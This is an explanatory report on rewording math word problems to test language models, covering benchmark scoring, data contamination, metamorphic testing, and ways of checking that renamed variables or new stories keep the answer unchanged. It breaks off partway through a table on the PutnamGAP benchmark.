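# Rewording math word problems without changing the answer: variable substitution, context substitution and full rewriting

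## Math word problems and the four ways of rewording them

A math word problem is an exercise that gives its numbers and conditions in ordinary language, usually as a short story, so the solver must first work out which calculation to do. For example, a baker has 40 rolls, puts x rolls in each of 4 bags and has 12 rolls left. The bags hold 4x rolls in total, so 40 − 4x = 12 and x = 7. The letter x is the problem's variable, a name in the text for an unknown quantity. The baker, the rolls and the bags are its context. Replacing the rolls and bags with books and shelves would not change the equation or the answer.

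Researchers use large sets of such problems, called benchmarks, to measure how well language models do mathematics. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A person who can solve the problem about the baker can normally solve the one about the books, and ideally a model could too. To test this, researchers take a benchmark problem (the seed problem), reword it without changing its answer, and give the model both the seed and the reworded variant.

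### How the benchmarks score a model

Much of this research starts from two benchmarks. One is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems written by people, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one of them, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

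The other benchmark, MATH, is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty, and set 5,000 aside for testing. Only some of these are word problems. In one, a boy called Tom picks two marbles from a small collection. Another gives only the equation x² + 2x = i, and the solver must find the product of the real parts of its two solutions.

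On both benchmarks, a model's accuracy is the share of problems for which its final answer matches the reference answer. For GSM8K, a program typically extracts the last number in the model's output and checks that it equals the reference exactly, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). For MATH, the model puts its answer inside a box command, and the program compares the contents with the reference, ignoring differences in form such as 0.5 versus 1/2.

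The working isn't graded, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached through flawed reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues note does happen. The evaluation program can also mark correct answers wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran MATH's own reference solutions through a public evaluation program and got a score of about 70%, because the program removed the box around the final answer before the step that needed it. Its developers fixed this in August 2025, so some MATH scores published before then are probably too low.

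Scores on both benchmarks have risen sharply. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH problems, and the team doubted that larger models alone would ever reach high scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the best scores up to December 2025, lists GSM8K and MATH among the benchmarks on which leading models have passed 90%. Some developers have stopped reporting these scores. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released with no reported score on MATH-500, a widely used sample of 500 MATH problems.

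### What a high score leaves open

A model that scores 90% on a benchmark may have worked out all of its correct answers, or it may have got some of them right because the problems or their solutions were in its training data, which is called contamination. Contamination can happen without bad faith, because developers train on text from the web, where people have been posting GSM8K and MATH problems since 2021.

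*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes mild from severe data contamination. In the mild form, the training data contain a benchmark's practice problems, and a model trained on 10,000 GSM8K-style questions may complete the next one by repeating a familiar pattern. In the severe form, the training data contain the test problems themselves or near-duplicates of them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of the severe form. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished questions. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate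 of exact completion was 0.0%. Qwen's training data therefore very likely included many of the MATH-500 problems.

Other models show this too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH for four small open models, ranging from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with a baseline of about 14.8% for the older Pythia-1.4B. The paper concludes that the models solve a substantial fraction of the problems from memory. That conclusion goes further than the scores, which show only that a model has seen the text, not that it answered from memory.

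Schaeffer and colleagues built an extreme case of memorization by training small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With around 100 copies, accuracy on the test problems rose to nearly its maximum. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers and the logic, accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04%, no better than that of models trained without the test set. These models' success therefore depended on the familiar wording. But the largest had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and without the leaked problems the models could do essentially no competition mathematics, so they had almost no skill to combine with memory.

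In larger models, memorization and reasoning do mix. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems matching GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and those more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The leading models at the time showed little or no gap. Even the models with clear gaps could do a good deal of arithmetic. Microsoft's small Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new set. So a contaminated model may well be able to reason, and a high score alone does not show how much of it came from memory.

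Wording can also matter without contamination. A model that has never seen a particular problem might still do better when the phrasing is familiar from textbooks than when it is unusual. An audit of the training data for copies of the benchmark would not detect this effect.

### Four families of rewording

Testing a model on new problems, such as those in GSM1k, rules out memory of the old ones as an explanation for its score, but researchers must then show that the new set is no harder than the old. Among other checks, Zhang and colleagues gave people timed tests, in which they finished about 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones in fifteen minutes. The model's scores on the two sets are still averages over different problems. Rewording gives each seed problem a partner with the same mathematics, so researchers can compare the model's answers pair by pair.

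The four families of rewording come from *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025), a paper from the company Got It Education. The motive is practical. Teachers reword questions between exams so that students cannot pass on the answers, and they expect the new version to be as hard as the old. A model used as a tutor or marker will also meet the same problem in many wordings, so Kirtane and colleagues expected no fall in accuracy. Most of the 34 models they tested became less accurate. The idea is somewhat older than the paper, since Khanna, Rastogi and colleagues, in a post for the education company MathGPT.ai, date the company's own test of this kind to 2024.

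Applied to the baker, the four families look like this:

| Version | Text | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed problem | A baker has 40 rolls. She fills 4 bags with x rolls each and has 12 rolls left. Find x. | | |
| Variable substitution | A baker has 40 rolls. She fills 4 bags with n rolls each and has 12 rolls left. Find n. | The letter: x becomes n | Story, sentences and numbers; the equation, now 40 − 4n = 12; the answer, 7 |
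| Context substitution | A librarian has 40 books. She fills 4 shelves with x books each and has 12 books left. Find x. | The story: person, objects and containers | The build of the sentences; x and the numbers; 40 − 4x = 12; the answer, 7 |
| Full rewriting with fixed variables | From a crate of 40 tulip bulbs, a gardener planted 4 equal rows, and 12 bulbs were still in the crate afterwards. If x is the number of bulbs in each row, what is x? | The story and all the sentences | x and the numbers; 40 − 4x = 12; the answer, 7 |
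| Full rewriting with changed variables | From a crate of 40 tulip bulbs, a gardener planted 4 equal rows, and 12 bulbs were still in the crate afterwards. If n is the number of bulbs in each row, what is n? | The story, all the sentences and the letter | The numbers; the equation, now 40 − 4n = 12; the answer, 7 |

Kirtane and colleagues number these variations 1 to 4, in the same order. The body of their paper describes only the last three. An appendix illustrates variable substitution with a problem about two dog walkers, Denali and Nate, in which y replaces every x. All four variations are meant to keep the numbers, the solution logic (the equations or counting steps that lead to the answer) and the answer. Giving the baker 44 rolls, or having her eat two of them, would make a different problem.

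The two full rewritings in the table above differ only by one letter. In the dog-walking example, the stories differ too. Variation 3 is about two farmers and their crops, while variation 4 is about two book collectors, so anyone comparing a model's results on the two is comparing stories as well as letters.

Seed problems for this scheme also need both a variable to rename and a story to replace. The problem about Beth's cookies has no variable, and Cobbe and colleagues say that the vast majority of GSM8K problems can be solved without defining one. The equation x² + 2x = i lacks a story. Kirtane and colleagues, who also wanted fairly difficult problems, took 65 seeds from MATH and 65 from past competition questions outside it. Conclusions from such a test apply most directly to problems that have both a variable and a story.

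Rewording does not remove every trace of contamination, because a model that has seen several wordings of a seed question may easily answer another. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this filter can miss a paraphrase. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) paraphrases all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, keeping the numbers and answers intact, and leaks half of the paraphrased questions to a model during training. The paper treats this as a harder form of contamination, because verbatim memory cannot explain the model's gains.

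### Drop, flips and loss rate

Suppose that a model attempts 100 seed problems and one variant of each. It solves 80 seeds and 76 variants. Those totals leave out how the two sets of answers overlap, which might be as follows:

| | Variant solved | Variant missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed solved | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Seed missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the seeds minus accuracy on the variants, here 80% − 76%, or 4 percentage points. A flip is a problem that the model solves as a seed but misses as a variant, and 10 of the 100 problems are flips. The loss rate is the number of flips divided by the number of seeds the model solved, here 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

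The drop is the smallest of these numbers because it subtracts the 6 gains from the 10 losses. With the same totals of 80 and 76, the model could have lost as few as 4 problems and gained none, or lost as many as 24 and gained all 20 that it had missed. The loss rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 30% with the same 4-point drop.

Loss rate also accounts for how many seeds a model solved originally. A weaker model that solves only 20 seeds, and also loses 10 and gains 6, has the same 4-point drop and the same 10 flips, but it has lost half of the seeds it had solved.

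Kirtane and colleagues report accuracies and drops for every model, and illustrate a flip with one worked example. In their main results, they subtract the seed score from the variant score, so a fall of 4 points appears as −4. Khanna and colleagues do the same, but one appendix table in *MathRobust-LV*, on a different benchmark, uses the opposite sign. In this report, a positive drop means that the variants were harder for the model, and a negative one means that they were easier.

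## What keeps the correct answer the same

An accuracy drop is evidence about a model only if each variant has the same correct answer as its seed. Researchers usually copy the answer from the seed without solving the variant. If a rewording accidentally changes the answer, the evaluation program marks a correct solution wrong, and in the results this looks the same as a failure to cope with new wording.

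### When the answer cannot change

A word problem consists of some quantities, the relations among them and a question about one of the quantities. In the problem about the baker, the quantities are the 40 rolls, the 4 bags, the x rolls in each bag and the 12 rolls left over. The relation is 40 = 4x + 12, and the question is what x equals. The correct answer is the only value of x that satisfies every relation. If several values satisfy them all, or none does, the problem has no single correct answer.

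A rewording always preserves the answer if it gives each quantity a new name, states the same relations with the same numbers, and asks for the same quantity under its new name. Any values that fit the old text then fit the new one, and vice versa. For example, 7 satisfies both 40 − 4x = 12 and 40 − 4n = 12, whether n counts rolls, books or tulip bulbs.

The renaming has to be consistent. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing models on logic problems, replaces a name everywhere it occurs with one that the problem does not already use. Reusing an existing name could give two different quantities the same letter.

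The relations also include facts that the story implies but doesn't state. A baker with 40 rolls and bags that hold 6 rolls each needs 7 bags to carry them all. A household with 40 litres of heating oil that burns 6 litres a day has enough for 6⅔ days. Both answers come from dividing 40 by 6, but the baker has to round up to a whole number of bags. In counting problems, the answer can also depend on whether the objects are distinguishable. A rewriter therefore has to compare what the two stories imply as well as what they state.

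When both versions are written as formulas, a computer can check that they are the same problem. *SOVER* (2026) does this for optimization problems, where the goal is to find the best choice within given limits. A language model proposes which variable in one version corresponds to which in the other. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true, then checks that this match preserves the permitted choices and their ranking. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) explains how such a solver compares two formulas. The solver searches for a case in which they disagree, which it can return as a counterexample. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. For a word problem, someone must first translate the text into formulas, and the solver cannot detect mistakes in that translation.

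### Numbers, solution logic and answer

Kirtane and colleagues aimed to preserve all three, but a rewording can keep one or two and lose the rest.

A rewording can keep every number and still change the answer. Suppose the baker has 40 rolls and wants to put x rolls in each of 4 bags, but is 12 rolls short. The text still contains 40, 4 and 12, but now 4x = 52 and x = 13. An evaluation program that used the old answer, 7, would mark this correct solution wrong.

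A rewrite must also keep the problem as difficult as the seed. If the baker has 3 rolls and bakes 4 more, the total is still 7, and the program would mark a correct solution right, but the problem has become a single addition. If a model solves this version and misses the seed, the result is no evidence about wording, because the new problem is easier.

A rewording can keep the numbers and the answer but change the steps. Suppose the baker divides 40 rolls equally among 4 bags, then takes out 12 rolls, the same number from each bag. Each bag then holds 40/4 − 12/4 = 10 − 3 = 7 rolls. The seed takes one subtraction and one division, (40 − 12)/4, while this version takes an extra division. For a test of wording, it is safer to count the steps than to treat the logic as the same because the expressions are algebraically equivalent, since each step gives the model another chance to make an error.

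A reworded problem has the same answer as the original if the numbers, the relations and the question all stay the same. Solving the variant from its own text is therefore a way to check the rewording, since a different answer means that at least one of these three has changed.

A change of meaning can be harmless in one problem but alter the answer in another. In one of Kirtane and colleagues' seed problems, a professor picks six different integers from 1 to 46 whose base-ten logarithms add up to an integer. The variant requires the sum to be a "whole number", a term that many textbooks use only for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The answer stays the same because the logarithms of numbers from 1 to 46 are never negative. If the professor could also pick numbers below 1, the new wording might rule out some selections that the old wording allowed.

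### The dog walkers and the book collectors

The problem that Kirtane and colleagues use to illustrate their method contains a more serious change. In the seed, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both are paid per dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same in two situations: Denali takes on 4x more dogs while Nate stays at 12, or x of Nate's dogs move to Denali. The solver must find x, which is not 0. If every dog earns the same fee, the ratio of pay is the ratio of dogs, so

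(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x).

Multiplying out gives 192 + 32x − 4x² = 192 + 12x, which simplifies to 4x(x − 5) = 0. Since x is not 0, it must be 5. The ratios are then 36 to 12 and 21 to 7, both 3 to 1.

In the fourth variation, Alice has 16 rare first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio between the number of her first editions and the number of his signed copies "would remain the same" if she added 4y first editions or if he gave her y signed copies. The printed solution is the seed's solution with y in place of x, and its answer is again 5. The paper does not discuss other readings of the problem, so the arithmetic that follows is not from the paper.

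When a dog moves from Nate to Denali, Nate's count falls by one and Denali's rises by one, because both are counts of dogs. When a signed copy moves from Bob to Alice, Bob's signed copies fall by one, but Alice's first editions stay at 16. They would rise only if the signed book were also a first edition, which the problem does not state. Read literally, then, the variant gives

(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y).

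Multiplying out gives 192 + 32y − 4y² = 192, or 4y(8 − y) = 0. The problem requires a positive integer, so y = 8. The ratios are then 48 to 12 and 16 to 4, both 4 to 1, and Bob has enough copies to give away. A model that answers 8 correctly solves the problem as worded, but the evaluation program would mark that answer wrong.

The word "remain" causes a second difficulty. The seed compares two imagined situations, but a ratio that remains the same normally stays as it is now, 16 to 12. On that reading, Alice's 4y extra books must leave the ratio unchanged, so y = 0. The problem rules out that value, so this reading leaves no answer.

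An appendix to the paper prints the full text of every version, but the 4 is missing from the seed there. Denali starts walking "x more dogs", so the equation becomes (16 + x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x). The numerators are equal, so either the denominators are also equal and x = 0, or both numerators are zero and x = −16. Neither is an admissible number of dogs. The first three variations also lack the 4, but the fourth has it. The third has another problem, because its two farmers grow different crops, and giving away one crop does not increase the other.

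| Version and reading | Equation | Solutions | Admissible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog walkers, main text | (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x) | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Book collectors, printed solution | (16 + 4y)/12 = (16 + y)/(12 − y) | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Book collectors, read literally | (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y) | 0 and 8 | 8 |
| Book collectors, ratio stays as it is now | (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/12 | 0 | none |
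| Dog walkers, appendix | (16 + x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x) | 0 and −16 | none |
| Farmers, appendix, read literally | (16 + x)/12 = 16/(12 − x) | 0 and −4 | none |

The missing 4 may be only a misprint in the appendix. In a small trial that appears to have used this problem, several models answered the original correctly every time, which they could hardly have done without the 4. The mix-up between first editions and signed copies is also in the main text, so it is not just an appendix misprint. It could easily be fixed by having both collectors own first editions and saying that the ratio would be the same in either case.

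Kirtane and colleagues gave two language models, Claude and Gemini, each seed problem with its answer, asked them for variants, and then checked the variants by hand. The mistake in the book problem is easy to miss when comparing it with the seed, because all the numbers are right and the solution matches the seed's line by line. It appears only when someone solves the new problem from its own text. One example can't show how many of the 520 variants have such a flaw, but this is the example the paper presents.

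### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic testing. An ordinary test requires knowing the correct output for each input, and often nobody does. Metamorphic testing instead compares the outputs for related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Chen. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, date the idea to 1998 and give the square function as an example. Since x² = (−x)², a program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7. If it returns 49 for one and 48 for the other, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing what 7² is.

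Such a test relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. For a reworded math problem, the rule is that if two texts pose the same problem, they must get the same answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the general version for language models: "if you paraphrase the input, the output should stay the same".

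A tester without reference answers could check whether the model gives the same answer to both texts, but this would miss cases in which the model is wrong in the same way twice. In the logic tests in *LGMT*, Zhou and colleagues found that between 9.8% and 29.4% of pairs were of this kind, depending on the model and the prompt. Math benchmarks avoid this problem because each seed comes with a reference answer. Researchers instead use the metamorphic relation to justify copying the seed's answer to the variant. If the two texts do not pose the same problem, researchers have no reason to expect the copied answer to be right.

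The relation between the inputs is exact for the square function, since −7 is the negative of 7, but it is much less certain for ordinary language. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 metamorphic relations and tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment. In 18% of cases, the outputs broke the expected relation. Three of the team inspected 967 of these violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input, as when an automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul".

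These were not math problems, and many of the changes were cruder than a careful rewriter would make, so the 38% figure for false alarms is not an estimate for reworded benchmarks. But a related finding probably carries over. Cho and colleagues reran the failing tests, for ten runs in all. Of the violations caused by a faulty altered input, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real model faults. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove broken variants, because a model that reads the book problem literally will answer 8 every time.

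Whether a change is safe also depends on the question. Cho and colleagues note that a question about the tallest building keeps its answer when "tallest" becomes "highest". But changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may alter the correct sentiment score, although dictionaries list the words as synonyms. *LGMT* gives a similar example from logic, where "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not. A list of safe synonyms therefore can't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

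### Ways of checking a variant

Rewritten benchmarks contain errors, sometimes many. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *LGMT*, describes three ways a rewrite can fail. It may be ambiguous or leave out information, contain conditions that cannot all hold, or come with the wrong reference answer. Across three earlier rewriting methods, *RePro* found correct answers for 87% to 95% of the rewritten GSM8K problems and 80% to 87% of the rewritten MATH problems. The method closest to full rewriting, ITD, changes the wording but is meant to keep the numerical relations and the calculation. Its rates were 89% for GSM8K and 81% for MATH.

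These figures are rough. The team judged the other methods with its own verification procedure and some human help. The GSM8K results are also hard to reconcile. On the 88% of problems that *RePro* rewrote, the paper reports a rate of only 81% for ITD, which would mean more wrong answers in that part of the set than in the whole set. Even so, an error rate of 10% would be far too high for a test meant to detect drops of two or three points.

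One way to avoid such errors is to allow only changes that cannot affect the answer, such as having a program replace every x with an unused letter. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses only fixed operations on the text, partly to avoid the ambiguity that rewriting by a language model can introduce. However, fixed operations cannot produce a new story. Templates allow somewhat more variety, since a person writes the sentences once and a program fills in the names and numbers. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which translates such templates into other languages, checks automatically that each placeholder occurs as often as in the English original and that no new ones appear. This check would catch a lost number, but it would miss a change from "12 rolls left" to "12 rolls short", because the placeholders stay the same while the relation changes.

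*LGMT* goes further by changing the logical formula behind a problem according to known laws, then having a language model put the result back into words. The change to the formula is certain to preserve the correct answer, so only the translation can go wrong. To see how often it did, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for faulty reports among 360 reported inconsistencies. It flagged 54, and people confirmed that five of those were false, four because the meaning had changed and one because an output was misread. That is about 1.4% of the sample, but the true rate may be higher because people didn't check the other 306.

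Full rewriting cannot offer this kind of guarantee, so someone has to check the finished problem. The most direct method is to solve it without looking at the seed or its answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did something similar with the original problems of fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They rejected 26 of 300 GSM8K problems as badly written and corrected one answer. One of the GSM8K problems begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty. In SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, they rejected 27 of 300 and corrected three answers.

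Agreement among the models does not prove that a question is sound, because they may all give the intended answer to an ambiguous one. Vendrow and colleagues point this out, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that their study had missed. The book problem could be missed in the same way if every solver added Bob's gift to Alice's count, but a single answer of 8 would be enough to flag it.

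A formal proof can make the calculation certain, but it can't guarantee that the text was read correctly. *RePro* translates each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and keeps the problem only if a program finds a valid proof of its answer. Zhou and colleagues report that all the answers retained in this way are correct, but they largely define a correct answer as one that passes this test. A language model still has to judge whether the Lean statement matches the English text, and must find the two consistent three times in a row. A proof that (16 + 4y)/12 = (16 + y)/(12 − y) has 5 as its only nonzero solution would be valid, but it would leave the mistake about the signed copies uncorrected. The procedure also loses many problems, producing rewrites for 88% of the GSM8K problems but only 59% of those from MATH.

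A language model can also judge whether the seed and the variant mean the same thing. For paraphrases, the judge should check that each text follows from the other, because a check in one direction can miss a dropped condition. If the baker has 40 rolls and 12 are left over, it follows that she has 40 rolls, but having 40 rolls doesn't imply that 12 are left over. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a program that estimates whether one text follows from another, and takes the lower of the two directions' scores. This check doesn't work for a new story, because nothing about a librarian's books follows from a baker's rolls, so the judge has to compare the mathematical structure instead.

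*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a judge in a system that keeps rewording a problem until the tested model fails. The judge receives the seed, its correct answer, the variant and the model's answer. Three graduate-level annotators checked samples of the reported failures and found 98% valid with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge, but only about 91% with GPT-4o-mini. In a further sample with the Qwen judge, 59 of 60 GSM8K variants and 58 of 60 MATH variants were valid.

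A good judge makes few mistakes, but they matter more than usual in this system because the search stops as soon as it finds a variant that seems to keep the meaning and that the model gets wrong. A broken variant that the judge wrongly accepts meets both conditions, so the search tends to collect broken variants. The judge also has the seed's answer, which may lead it to read the intended relation into an unclear text.

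*EngTrace* (2025) is a set of engineering problems generated from 150 templates. Three model judges passed 147 of the templates after revisions, but a majority of the human experts rejected 15 of those in their first round of review. The experts worked more carefully than reviewers usually do, solving one problem from each template by hand before they saw the reference solution. They also received some templates with deliberate mistakes, without knowing which ones, and caught them all. All the templates eventually passed, but only after six rounds, which would be expensive for a large benchmark. For a set of 520 variants, it would be feasible to have someone at least solve each one before looking at the answer.

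### How broken variants inflate a drop

Suppose a model solves 95% of the seed problems and rewording has no effect on it, but 3% of the variants are broken, meaning that the answer copied from the seed is wrong for the new text. The model still solves 95% of the sound variants, but it reads the broken ones correctly and so never gives the copied answer. Its measured accuracy on the variants is 97% of 95%, or about 92.2%. The broken variants account for the entire drop of almost 3 points.

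More generally, let a be the model's accuracy on sound problems, b the share of broken variants, and g the share of those on which the model gives the copied answer anyway. Accuracy on the variants is then (1 − b)a + bg, and the false drop is

a − [(1 − b)a + bg] = b(a − g).

This effect is larger for stronger models. With 3% of variants broken and g = 0, a model that solves 95% of the seeds appears to lose 2.85 points, while one that solves 35% appears to lose only 1.05, because it would have missed many of the broken variants anyway. Reporting the loss rate instead of the drop removes this difference but not the error, since both models would show a loss rate of 3%.

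In *MathRobust-LV*, GPT-5 solved 97.69% of the 130 seeds and 96.92% of the 520 variants, missing 3 seeds and 16 variants. At its error rate on the seeds, it would have missed 12 variants, so the 0.77-point drop amounts to four extra misses. Four variants whose correct answer changed in the rewording would be enough to explain it.

The same numbers suggest that the set as a whole is not badly broken. GPT-5 missed only 16 variants, so flawed ones can't have lowered its score by more than about 3 points. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a much smaller model, dropped 11.5 points, or about 60 variants. Broken texts could explain that whole drop only if GPT-5 gave the copied answer to dozens of flawed problems that the small model took literally. This may happen now and then, since a solver who assumes that Bob's gift adds to Alice's count will answer 5, but it is unlikely to happen dozens of times. Broken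 variants could therefore explain the smallest drops in the paper, but probably not the largest.

When a strong model is tested, checking whether rewording changed the correct answers takes little work, because someone only has to solve the few variants the model missed. For a fair result, the same person should also check a sample of the variants it got right. If the answer copied from the seed is no longer correct for a variant, the model can still get credit for that answer by misreading the text or remembering the seed.

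Seeds can be wrong too, but they affect the drop differently. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 GSM8K problems and found nine ambiguous questions and eleven wrong reference answers. If a variant inherits a wrong answer from its seed, a model that solves both problems correctly will be marked wrong on both, and the drop does not change. But a contaminated model may have memorized the seed's wrong answer. If it then solved the variant correctly, it would be marked right on the seed and wrong on the variant, so its correct reasoning would add to the drop.

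## Variable substitution

Variable substitution renames the variables in a problem and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In the problem about the baker, every x becomes n. If a problem has several variables, each needs a different new name. Numbers, operation signs and constants such as π stay the same because their meaning is already fixed.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, define variable renaming formally. They divide a model's vocabulary into interchangeable symbols, such as x and n, and symbols with a fixed identity, such as 4, + and π. A renaming is a one-to-one map f from the vocabulary to itself that permutes the interchangeable symbols and leaves the fixed symbols unchanged. Renaming a text means applying f to each symbol in it.

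### Alpha-equivalence

Logicians call two expressions alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. A variable is bound if the expression itself introduces it, as in "for every number x, x + 0 = x". Writing y instead of x gives the same statement. In "x > 3", x is free, so whether the statement is true depends on what x stands for elsewhere, and "y > 3" may be a different claim. Bound variables can also be renamed in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, where λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1 are both the function that adds 1 to its input.

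The variable x is free in the equation 40 − 4x = 12 by itself, but it is bound in the full word problem, where the task is to find the number x that satisfies the equation. Nothing outside the problem refers to the letter, so the version with n is alpha-equivalent to the seed.

Some answers contain a variable from the problem. If a problem gives a fixed surface area S and asks for the largest volume, the answer is a formula in S, so if S is renamed in the problem, it must also be renamed in the reference answer. Işık and Li therefore require that renaming variables in the input change the output only by the same renaming.

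In some logics, renaming a bound variable can change the meaning of an expression. *Simple Type Theory with Undefinedness, Quotation, and Evaluation* (2014) describes one whose expressions can refer to other expressions as pieces of notation. A puzzle written in English can also refer to its own notation. If each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, x + y is 24 + 25 = 49, but renaming x to a changes the sum to 1 + 25 = 26.

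### Clashing, partial and suggestive names

Suppose the baker has n rolls instead of 40, and the question asks for x in terms of n. Then n = 4x + 12, so x = (n − 12)/4. Renaming x to n merges two quantities into one and gives n = 4n + 12, whose only solution is −4. The standard rule for lambda expressions, as Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) state it in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, excludes this case because it allows x to be renamed to y only if y is not already free in the expression.

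Swapping the two letters is safe because x = 4n + 12 has the solution n = (x − 12)/4, which is the old answer with the letters exchanged. *A Practical View on Renaming* (Kulaš, 2017) discusses renaming in Prolog, a logic programming language. Strictly, a renaming is a permutation, so if z becomes y and u becomes z, then y must also become something, such as u. In practice, people often write down only the two changes they need, which causes errors if y already occurs in the text. A program that swaps x and n must also make both replacements at once, because changing every x to n and then every n to x leaves only x.

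Another mistake is to rename only some of the occurrences. If the baker puts x rolls in each bag and the last sentence says "Find n", n is undefined. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts consistent and inconsistent renaming in program code. Drawing a single permutation of the names and applying it everywhere leaves the program the same apart from its names, but drawing a new name separately for each occurrence cuts the links between where the program sets a value and where it uses it.

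Replacing each variable with its position in the list of variables catches partial renaming. *LeanTutor* (2026), a system for teaching proofs, uses this method to compare two stages of a proof. With it, the baker's seed and a faithful renaming both end in "Find var1", while the faulty version ends in "Find var2".

The old name can also cause errors if it is an ordinary word. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) describe a 1989 Putnam competition problem in which the parameter "a" was renamed "coefalpha". Their program also replaced the English article "a", producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". They noticed this in partial solutions that they had renamed for a later experiment, but they also used string replacement to make their problem variants, and a check for clashes between variable names would not catch this kind of error.

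Many letters also have a customary role. Most readers would take "find all x with x² < 10" to mean every real number between −√10 and √10. With n in place of x, many would list the seven integers from −3 to 3. The letter n implies a condition the text never states, so a rewriter should state what kind of number the variable is before renaming it. Renaming is safe in the baker's problem because its equation has only one solution, a whole number.

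In other cases, breaking a naming convention doesn't change the mathematics but may mislead the solver. If a cylinder has height r and radius h, its volume is πh²r, but someone working from habit will write πr²h. The letters e and i are riskier because they also name constants. The i in the MATH problem x² + 2x = i is the imaginary unit. Renaming i to k would replace a number with an unknown, and renaming x to i would give i² + 2i = i, which uses i for both the unknown and the constant.

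A renaming that avoids these faults leaves the story, sentences, numbers and equations unchanged. It tests whether a model keeps each name tied to its role in the problem, which Hao and colleagues call symbol-role binding. Memorization can still affect the result. *When Names Disappear* (2025), a study of program code, argues that variable names help models recall memorized pairs of code and output, and the x in a familiar math problem could have a similar effect.

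### PutnamGAP

The largest test of renaming uses the William Lowell Putnam Competition, a very hard annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Hao and colleagues collected all 1,051 of its problems from 1938 to 2024 and made four renamed variants of each, 4,204 in all. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, also has one variant per problem that changes the answer. OpenAI's o3 proposed the new names, and a program rejected any that already occurred in the problem. The names come in four styles:

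| Style | Example | New name for a radius r |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | populationDensity | radius |
| Unrelated | walnutVioletTerrace | monument |
| Misleading | primeFieldOrder, for a variable that is a real number | perimeterlength |
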